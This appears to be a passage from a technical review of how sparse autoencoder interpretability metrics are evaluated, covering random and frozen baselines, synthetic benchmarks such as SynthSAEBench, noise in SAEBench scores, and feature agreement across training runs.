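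They therefore made pairs of images that differ in one attribute. For birds, an image-editing model called Flux2 changed, for example, a plain breast to a spotted one and kept the bird, pose and background the same. For everyday scenes it only removed objects, because adding a car to a random photograph would often look absurd. A classifier and human reviewers then filtered the results, leaving 2,933 bird pairs and 2,534 scene pairs. Reviewers checked every scene pair, but only the bird pairs that the classifier had flagged. In a blind check of unflagged bird pairs, they rejected 10.7%, so roughly a tenth of the unflagged bird edits are probably faulty.

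The Targeted Attribute Perturbation Alignment Score, or TAPAScore, measures whether the matched features respond to the edits:

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

$\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the change in how often the features matched to the added attribute fire, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same change for the removed attribute. Suppose 100 edits turn birds' plain breasts into spotted ones. If the "spotted" features fire on 20 images before the edit and 70 after it, $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is 0.5. If the "plain" features fire on 80 before and 50 after, $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is −0.3, and the TAPAScore is 0.8. Features that always fire score 0, and features that fire at random score 0 on average. The highest possible score is 2 for the birds but 1 for the scenes, where nothing is added, so the two sets of scores are on different scales.

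TAPAScore separated trained from untrained SAEs more clearly than any other score in the study, dropping to nearly zero for untrained SAEs and random activations. It also gave different results from the matching score for large dictionaries. For TopK SAEs on the bird images with CLIP, the matching score (minus the baseline) rose until the dictionary reached 2,048 features, while TAPAScore peaked early and then fell sharply. On the scenes with CLIP, both scores rose at first, but TAPAScore then fell for three of the four SAE types.

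One possible reason is that features in larger dictionaries are more specific. A feature might fire only on the naturally spotted breasts of a few species. Several such features could together match "spotted breast" well on real photographs, but they might all fail to fire when an editor paints spots on a different species. If so, the features are still meaningful, but they detect something narrower than the label.

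Klotz and colleagues recommend moderate dictionary sizes, but their results support this mainly for CLIP. With DINOv2, TAPAScore declined less, and Matryoshka SAEs had their highest TAPAScores on the bird images at the largest sizes. Across all SAEs trained on CLIP, the matching score and TAPAScore were positively correlated for birds. For scenes, the correlation was near zero with groups of features and negative with single features. A good matching score therefore doesn't reliably indicate how features respond to edits, at least in complex scenes.

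They also checked the attributes that an edit was supposed to leave alone. Features matched to those attributes switched on or off in 21% of cases for birds and 12% for scenes. The paper describes these rates as low, but 21% seems fairly high for an edit that should change one thing. Some of the switching may come from unintended changes by the image editor. TAPAScore can't reflect this switching because it is calculated only from the attributes that were meant to change.

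### Good reconstructions from wrong features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, ran similar checks on SAEs for language models, starting with artificial data whose true features they knew. Each data point was a 100-dimensional vector, a sum of about 20 out of 3,200 random feature directions. They trained SAEs with 3,200 features, 20 of them active at a time, and counted a true feature as recovered if some SAE feature had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

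When every true feature was equally common, BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs had an explained variance of 0.67 to 0.73, meaning their reconstructions captured about 70% of the variation in the data. But they recovered almost none of the true features (BatchTopK recovered 3 of 3,200), while TopK recovered 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, explained variance was about 0.71. TopK recovered 43% of the features and the other types recovered 7 to 9%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common.

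Reconstruction is a weak test here because 3,200 directions fill a 100-dimensional space quite densely. By a rough calculation, 20 directions from a random dictionary could reconstruct more than 80% of the variance of any vector in that space, if one chose the best direction at every step. An SAE can't search that thoroughly, but an explained variance of 0.7 clearly doesn't require the true features.

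### SAEs with frozen random parts

Korznikov and colleagues then trained SAEs on real language models while keeping some of the weights random. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature fires, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions. One baseline freezes the encoder at its random starting values and another freezes the decoder. A "soft-frozen" decoder can change, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random start. These are the results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model:

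| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Sparse probing measures how accurately the single best feature predicts a concept, such as a person's profession. Causal editing measures whether changing features can change one fact in the model's output, such as the country a city is in, without changing others. In a separate test of automated interpretability, the judge model was right 90% of the time for the fully trained SAE and 88% for the soft-frozen one.

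Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs and that current metrics can't establish that features are meaningful. The conclusion about metrics seems right, but "match" is too strong. They compare the trained SAE with whichever baseline does best on each metric, and no single baseline does well on all of them. Guessing scores 0.50 in sparse probing, so the frozen encoder, at 0.64, has only about 60% of the trained SAE's advantage over chance. Across three layers in two models, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing. Each SAE had only three runs, so the remaining comparisons are weak evidence of no difference.

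Noise in the metrics also makes small gaps hard to interpret. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) repeated a sparse probing test of this kind on a fixed SAE from the same layer of the same model, changing only the random seed. Two SAEs scored once each would need to differ by about 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The fully trained SAE and the one with a frozen decoder differ by only 0.03, so one run of each could not show whether they perform differently or equally well.

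The frozen baselines also learn more than their names suggest. With a frozen decoder, the encoder still trains freely, so a feature can learn to fire on exactly the right inputs even though its direction is random. A metric that looks only at when features fire should give it credit for that. The soft-frozen decoder can learn useful directions too. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a random direction has essentially no chance of starting within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of a given concept. But suppose a feature starts at $\mathbf{d}_0$, at right angles to a concept direction $\mathbf{y}$. Training can move it to

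$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{d}_0 + 0.6\,\mathbf{y}$$

which satisfies the constraint and has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the concept. That may be enough for causal editing. The frozen encoder is the best null model for metrics based on firing, since only the features' thresholds can adapt, and it had the lowest sparse probing score in the table.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluation methods, not as a verdict on SAEs. They suggest training the frozen baselines alongside any new type of SAE and reporting the gap for each metric separately.

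Another way to run the check is to score the same SAE repeatedly during training, as Chanin did for the metrics in SAEBench, a widely used collection of tests. Two of these metrics measure how switching off selected features affects simple classifiers. With 500 features switched off, both scores fell as training went on. This is worse than a small gap between trained and untrained SAEs, because it would imply that the untrained one is better.

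### SAEs trained on random language models

All of these baselines use activations from a trained model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) instead randomized the language model itself and trained SAEs on it as usual. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. Some had the weights from before training, and others had new random weights on the same scale as the trained ones. A control kept the trained weights but gave each occurrence of a token a new random input vector, so the token's identity was lost.

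The automated interpretability scores covered 100 features from each SAE. For each feature, the judge decided whether marked words in a text were ones that activate it. In the larger models, scores were similar for trained and random networks, while the control was close to chance. The gap was wider in the smallest models. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, who found that such scores separated trained from random weights in a one-layer model.

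A random network can keep the structure of its input for a simple reason. If an input is a sum of a few concept directions, $\mathbf{x} = \sum_i z_i \mathbf{d}_i$, then multiplying it by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$W\mathbf{x} = \sum_i z_i\,(W\mathbf{d}_i)$$

which is a sum of equally few directions with the same strengths. An SAE can look for the new directions $W\mathbf{d}_i$ just as it would have looked for the old ones. Real networks also contain nonlinear steps, but in small simulations Heap and colleagues found that random networks with such steps preserved this structure and may even have made it sparser.

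The features they print from random networks are very simple. In all nine examples, the strongest activations fall on a single token, such as "trainers", "papers" or "small". A commenter in a GreaterWrong thread about these results argues that this explains the similar scores, because "fires on this token" is the easiest kind of description for a language model to apply. Bricken and colleagues also found many single-token features in their own test with random weights, and they could not make sense of the others.

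Heap and colleagues measured this difference by calculating the entropy of how each feature's activation was distributed over tokens, using its strongest examples. A feature that fires on one token has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight has 3 bits. Entropy was generally lower in the random networks and rose in later layers only in the trained ones. High entropy alone doesn't indicate quality, since the control also had it. But only the trained networks with ordinary input had features with both high entropy and accurate descriptions, and averaging the description scores over all features hides this group.

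### When the input already contains the concept

A random baseline can score high even when the metric is working correctly. A feature that fires exactly on "papers" agrees perfectly with the label "papers", so its F1 should be 1. But that score doesn't show that the network learned the concept. Apollo Research's *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* draws a similar distinction between features of the activations, which help explain their statistical structure, and features of the model, which the model's computations use.

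The choice of labels therefore determines how high a random baseline can score. Suppose the label is "bank of a river", and half the occurrences of "bank" refer to rivers. A feature that fires on every "bank" has recall 1 and precision 0.5, so its F1 is 0.67. A feature that uses the context could reach an F1 of 1. For the label "the word bank", both the trained and the random network could have a perfect detector, and we could not learn anything about the effect of training by comparing them.

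Protein language models read sequences of amino acids much as other language models read tokens. *InterPLM* (2024) compared SAE features with 433 biological concepts from the database Swiss-Prot, such as binding sites and structural patterns. SAEs trained on models with random weights had no features that matched these concepts, but had hundreds strongly associated with single amino acids. The random baseline therefore did well only on concepts that the input contains directly. Board games resemble the biological concepts in this respect, since Heap and colleagues note that in Karvonen and colleagues' chess experiments, SAEs were considerably better at finding meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones.

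An untrained baseline is not enough when a model's input comes from another trained model. *RumiFold* (2026) describes a language model that folds proteins using the output of a separate protein model, ESM-C. In an SAE trained on RumiFold's internal memory, 13.7% of the active features matched a Swiss-Prot label, compared with 1.1% for an untrained dictionary. This difference shows that training the SAE helped, but not that RumiFold learned the biological concepts itself. An SAE trained directly on the ESM-C input had labels for 21.3% of its features, so RumiFold may have inherited most of those concepts from ESM-C.

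## Do the scores track recovery of features that are known?

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers can't check directly whether an SAE that recovers them better gets a better score. Random baselines test only whether training produces better scores than chance. To test whether scores rise with feature quality, researchers make synthetic data. They choose a set of directions, decide when each is active, and add up the active ones to produce artificial activations. Then they train an SAE on the activations alone and compare its features with the directions they chose.

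Korznikov and colleagues did this with 3,200 true features. Several types of SAE reconstructed the data well but recovered almost none of those features. However, the true features fired independently of one another, which a language model's features presumably don't.

### SynthSAEBench

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) builds a larger and more realistic test, with 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. The most common feature fires on 40% of inputs and the rarest on 0.05%, and about 34 features are active at a time. Two thirds of the features form a hierarchy of 128 trees. A feature in a tree can fire only if its parent fires, and features with the same parent never fire together, just as "dog" and "bird" both imply "animal" but exclude each other. Weak random correlations link the other features too.

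The standard SAE for this test has 4,096 features, so even a perfect SAE of this size would miss three quarters of the true features. It is this small because a real model presumably has more features than any SAE trained on it.

### Three measures of recovery

The mean matched cosine compares directions. Let $\mathbf{w}_j$ be the direction of SAE feature $j$ and $\mathbf{d}_i$ that of true feature $i$, both of length 1. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing $\mathcal{M}$ with the highest total similarity, and the score is the average over the pairs:

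$$\text{mean matched cosine} = \frac{1}{\min(L,N)}\sum_{(i,j)\in\mathcal{M}} |\mathbf{w}_j\cdot\mathbf{d}_i|$$

where $L$ is the number of SAE features and $N$ the number of true ones. Uniqueness drops the one-to-one rule. Each SAE feature picks its most similar true feature, and uniqueness is the number of different true features picked, divided by $L$. F1 uses the same free choice, but compares when the two features fire, and averages over the SAE's features.

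Suppose an SAE has two features, A and B, with these similarities to two true features:

| | True feature 1 | True feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.10 |

Pairing A with true feature 1 would leave B with feature 2, for a total cosine of 0.85. The Hungarian algorithm instead pairs A with 2 and B with 1, for a total of 1.30 and a mean matched cosine of 0.65. If A and B are each matched to their closest true feature independently, both match feature 1, so uniqueness is 0.5 and F1 is computed for both as detectors of feature 1. That F1 would not show that the SAE has no good detector for feature 2.

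None of the three measures corrects for chance. In 768 dimensions, the best match for a random direction among 16,384 others has an average cosine of about 0.15, so random directions would have a mean matched cosine of about 0.15. Their uniqueness would be much higher. If 4,096 random directions each pick one of 16,384 true features, they pick about 3,620 different ones, for a uniqueness of 0.88. With 16,384 random directions, uniqueness would be 0.63, so it also depends on dictionary size. The floor for F1 depends on prevalence, as it does with human labels. An SAE feature that always fires has an F1 of 0.57 for the most common true feature and 0.001 for the rarest.

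The mean matched cosine also ignores how features fire and any true features without a partner. An SAE with 4,096 perfect directions scores 1 even though it misses the other 12,288. Very different dictionaries can also have the same score. One that recovers 80% of its features perfectly and the rest at chance level scores 0.83, as does one in which every feature has a cosine of 0.83. Their recovery rates are 80% and 100% if the threshold for recovery is 0.8, but 80% and 0% if it is 0.9. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, makes the related point that recovery percentages depend on how one matches the directions.

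### One SAE, conflicting scores

F1 and mean matched cosine conflict most clearly when the number of features an SAE activates per input changes. Chanin varied this number from 15 to 45 for five types of SAE. As it increased, F1 fell steadily for four types and peaked at 25 to 30 for Matryoshka SAEs, but mean matched cosine rose gently or levelled off. The extra activations are mostly false positives, which lower precision without affecting the feature directions. A researcher would therefore choose fewer active features when tuning by F1 than when tuning by cosine.

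Making the strength of each true feature more variable also moved the two scores in opposite directions for every type of SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that this variation makes directions easier to learn but makes weak firings hard to distinguish from interference by overlapping features.

Reconstruction quality can rank SAEs differently from cosine and F1 scores. Matching Pursuit SAEs, which choose their active features one after another, had the best reconstructions but poor cosine and F1 scores. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased the overlap between true features, these SAEs reconstructed even better but scored worse on cosine and F1. Matryoshka SAEs had poor reconstructions but generally the best features, with a top F1 of about 0.88.

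Simple classifiers trained on these activations with the true labels reached an F1 of 0.974, so the activations allow a higher score than 0.88. The classifiers' accuracy was 0.9998, which again shows how uninformative accuracy is for rare features.

### How much does a score vary on the same SAE?

In the first part of an audit of SAEBench, Chanin ran each metric five times on one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, with different random seeds. Some of the metrics need a short explanation:

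- *Sparse probing* can use one or several SAE features per concept. One version has 5 datasets and a newer one, sae-probes, has 113.
- *RAVEL* is a causal editing test. Its "cause" score measures whether the chosen fact changes, its "isolation" score measures whether other facts stay the same, and "disentangle" is the mean of the two.
- *Spurious Correlation Removal* (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned to confuse two concepts, such as profession and gender. It switches off the features most associated with the unwanted concept and measures how much of the confusion disappears.
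- *Targeted Probe Perturbation* (TPP) switches off the features that matter most to one classifier and measures how much more this harms that classifier than others.

| Metric | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 feature | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Sparse probing, 5 features | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 |
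| RAVEL disentangle | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| RAVEL cause | 0.676 | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 features off | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 features off | 0.094 | 0.083 |

The last column gives the smallest difference between two SAEs, each evaluated once, that is reliable at the 95% level. It is about 3.9 times the standard deviation of the five scores. For TPP with 50 features switched off, this difference is almost as large as the score itself.

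In the two RAVEL rows, "disentangle" is far more stable than one of its own components. This must be because "cause" and "isolation" move in opposite directions from run to run, so their errors nearly cancel. Someone who reported only one of the components could easily mistake this run-to-run variation for a difference between SAEs.

### Do better SAEs score higher?

A metric can be perfectly repeatable and still measure the wrong thing. For the second part, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, covering five types at seven levels of sparsity, and built synthetic versions of three metrics. The comparison also included three deliberately damaged SAEs and a perfect oracle, whose features were exactly the first 4,096 true ones. These are some of the rank correlations across the 35 trained SAEs:

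| Metric | With mean matched cosine | With F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 feature | +0.70 | +0.31 |
| Sparse probing, 16 features | +0.49 | −0.22 |
| SCR, 10 features off | +0.65 | +0.41 |
| SCR, 500 features off | −0.64 | −0.42 |
| TPP, 10 features off | −0.03 | −0.69 |

Sparse probing did best, and TPP scores at the standard setting of 10 features were unrelated to the quality of the directions. The oracle's SCR score at 10 features was lower than those of 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, although SCR looks acceptable at that setting. With 500 features switched off, better SAEs tended to get worse scores.

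Chanin counts a metric as valid if it tracks either the cosine or F1, which is fairly lenient. Sparse probing mostly tracks the cosine, because the classifier learns a threshold for each feature and so doesn't penalize a feature that fires too often. Those false alarms would matter to someone who uses an SAE feature directly as a detector. Sparse probing scores also bunch near the maximum. With 16 features, nearly every trained SAE had an accuracy above 0.99, although their mean matched cosines ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

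Scores based only on firing, which include all the detector metrics for human labels, also can't show that a feature's direction is wrong. Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a real SAE, so that every feature still fired on the same inputs but contributed the wrong direction to the reconstruction. Sparse probing fell only from 0.858 to 0.857, and automated interpretability stayed at 0.790, but RAVEL disentangle fell from 0.70 to 0.29 and SCR fell to zero.

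### Do scores improve with training, and do they agree?

The third part tracked scores during training. Sparse probing, sae-probes, RAVEL disentangle and automated interpretability all improved. TPP improved with at most 10 features switched off but declined with 50 or more. SCR declined for two of the four SAEs, even at its standard setting.

Chanin recommends reconstruction and the metrics that improved, and advises against SCR, TPP and the separate RAVEL scores. Automated interpretability and RAVEL passed fewer tests than these recommendations suggest, because synthetic data contain no language and so couldn't be used to check them against the ground truth. Reconstruction was the steadiest measure, but the Matching Pursuit results show that it can favour the wrong type of SAE.

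Even the recommended metrics do not reliably distinguish similar SAEs. When Chanin compared four SAEs with clearly different designs, the metrics' rankings had a mean correlation of 0.44. For four variants of one Matryoshka design, the mean correlation was 0.08, so the metrics ranked them almost independently of each other. Chanin trained each variant three times, and the choice of variant explained clearly more of the variation than chance would for only 7 of 34 scores. Four of these measured reconstruction or related basic properties, and the other three were RAVEL disentangle and two versions of sae-probes.

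A correlation of 0.08 doesn't prove that the metrics are bad. If the four variants have equally good features, there is no correct ranking to agree on. But many papers on new SAE designs report differences of about this size, and a design that beats the others on one metric could well do worse than them on another.

### What the average hides about rare features

*Inference and Learning in Sparse Autoencoders as Natural Gradient Flow* (Vafaii, Rao and colleagues, 2026) uses SynthSAEBench with 16,384 SAE features, as many as there are true features. It reports macro F1, the average F1 over all true features after one-to-one matching, and the same average for the least frequent quarter. The table also shows the average F1 for the other three quarters, calculated from these two averages. A plus sign marks an improved training recipe. BeFOND is the paper's own method, in which overlapping features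 compete over several steps to explain each input.

| SAE | Mean matched cosine | Macro F1 | Rarest quarter | Other three quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BatchTopK+ | 0.81 | 0.68 | 0.59 | 0.72 |
| Matching Pursuit | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Matryoshka+ | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| JumpReLU+ | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| BeFOND | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.98 |

JumpReLU+ has a slightly higher macro F1 than Matryoshka+. It is clearly better on the more common features and clearly worse on the rare ones, and these differences nearly cancel in the average. Each of these results comes from a single training run, so the exact gaps are uncertain. BatchTopK+ and Matching Pursuit have the same mean matched cosine, but their F1 on rare features differs by more than 0.2. False positives may explain part of this difference, because they lower F1 especially on rare features and BatchTopK+ had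 45 features active per input, compared with 30 for Matching Pursuit.

Macro F1 at least weights rare and common features equally. A score that pooled all firings would give the most common feature 800 times the weight of the rarest, so results on the rarest quarter of features would barely affect it.

The training recipe also mattered as much as the type of SAE. With its original recipe, JumpReLU had a mean matched cosine of 0.48 instead of 0.86, because about half of its features never fired. Ranking SAE types by recovery therefore partly measures how well each type was tuned.

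### Do separate runs find the same features?

Researchers can't measure recovery on a real model, but they can train an SAE twice with different random seeds and match the two dictionaries. Chanin cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that only about 30% of features recur across seeds.

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, changed the amount of training data instead. They compared SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. Benchmark scores were often close even for the smallest amount. For one ReLU SAE with about 16,000 features, the automated interpretability score was 0.703 with 5 million tokens and 0.712 with 500 million, which is within the noise that Chanin measured. (Sparse probing with one feature did improve, from 0.756 to 0.805.)

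The features themselves agreed much less. Ghosh and colleagues matched encoder and decoder directions separately, and counted a feature as shared if both matchings paired it with the same feature at a cosine similarity above 0.7.

| Training tokens | Same partner, BatchTopK | Shared, BatchTopK | Shared, ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 67% | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 80% | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 83% | 29% | 47% |

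Matched features can have different meanings. In one matched pair of moderately similar features, one responded to medical topics and the other to mathematical expressions and code. A paper that names individual features therefore needs more than a good benchmark score to show that another run would find them too.

The study has no second run on 500 million tokens, so it doesn't show how much agreement was possible. If two full runs with different seeds shared only 30% of their features, 29% would be close to the limit. In two of the three matched pairs the paper prints, both features have the same position in their dictionaries. This suggests the runs started from the same random weights, which would make agreement more likely.

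Definitions of agreement also differ. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports both the strict count of shared features and the fraction of features whose best match exceeds 0.7. The second figure can be much higher because several features may have the same best match.

*Beyond SAEs* (2026) uses the Hungarian-matched cosine to measure both recovery of true features and consistency between runs, but the same score means different things in the two cases. Suppose two runs each learn a feature with a cosine of 0.8 to the true direction, and their errors are unrelated. Their cosine with each other is then about $0.8^2$, or 0.64, so they fail a threshold of 0.7 even though both are fairly close to the true direction. Conversely, if both runs merge two perpendicular true features into one halfway between them, they agree perfectly, but their cosine with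 either true feature is only 0.71.

Low agreement may also exaggerate how much the runs differ. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) found in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* that features that change between runs each contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and together span much the same subspaces from run to run. If a concept occupies a plane instead of a single direction, one run can describe it with two directions and another with the same two rotated by 45 degrees. Every matched cosine is then 0.71, although both runs found the same plane.

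### From synthetic features to human concepts

A human concept may combine several true features, such as uppercase and lowercase "L". To imitate this, Chanin included tasks in which the label was a logical combination of two or three true features. On these tasks, sparse probing with 16 SAE features correlated at +0.87 with the mean matched cosine, compared with +0.48 for a single SAE feature. When the label was one true feature, a single SAE feature did better than 16. The best number of features therefore depends on how the model represents the concept, which researchers usually don't know.

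A probe can also succeed on a concept that the SAE has no feature for. Chanin tested this with true features so rare that the SAE was not expected to learn them. On the standard data, scores for these features were only weakly correlated with the SAE's quality, as they should be. On two variants of the data, the correlation rose to about +0.7, apparently because other SAE features fired together with the missing ones.

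SCR's correlation with the mean matched cosine also varied with the data, from +0.90 to −0.10 across variants. Each variant had only five trained SAEs, so these figures are imprecise, but they make it risky to generalize from one synthetic dataset. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows the right settings for the number of features, their correlations or their hierarchy, and that some concepts may not be directions. They present SynthSAEBench as a minimum test, since an SAE that fails when its assumptions hold is unlikely to do better on a real model. Similarly, a metric that ranks a perfect SAE below ordinary ones has a serious problem, but one that passes this test could still fail on real text, where labels contain errors and concepts have fuzzy boundaries.

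BeFOND's lead over other SAEs on synthetic data carried over to a real model, at least for large dictionaries, but it was far smaller. Its macro F1 on synthetic data was 0.97, against 0.85 for the next best SAE in the table. On Gemma 2 2B, Vafaii and colleagues measured how well single features predicted human-labelled concepts in the 113 sae-probes datasets. With about 16,000 features, BeFOND had an accuracy of 0.771 and the best competitor trained on the same amount of data had 0.768, a difference too small to be reliable by Chanin's threshold. With 524,000 features, the accuracies were 0.789 and 0.774.
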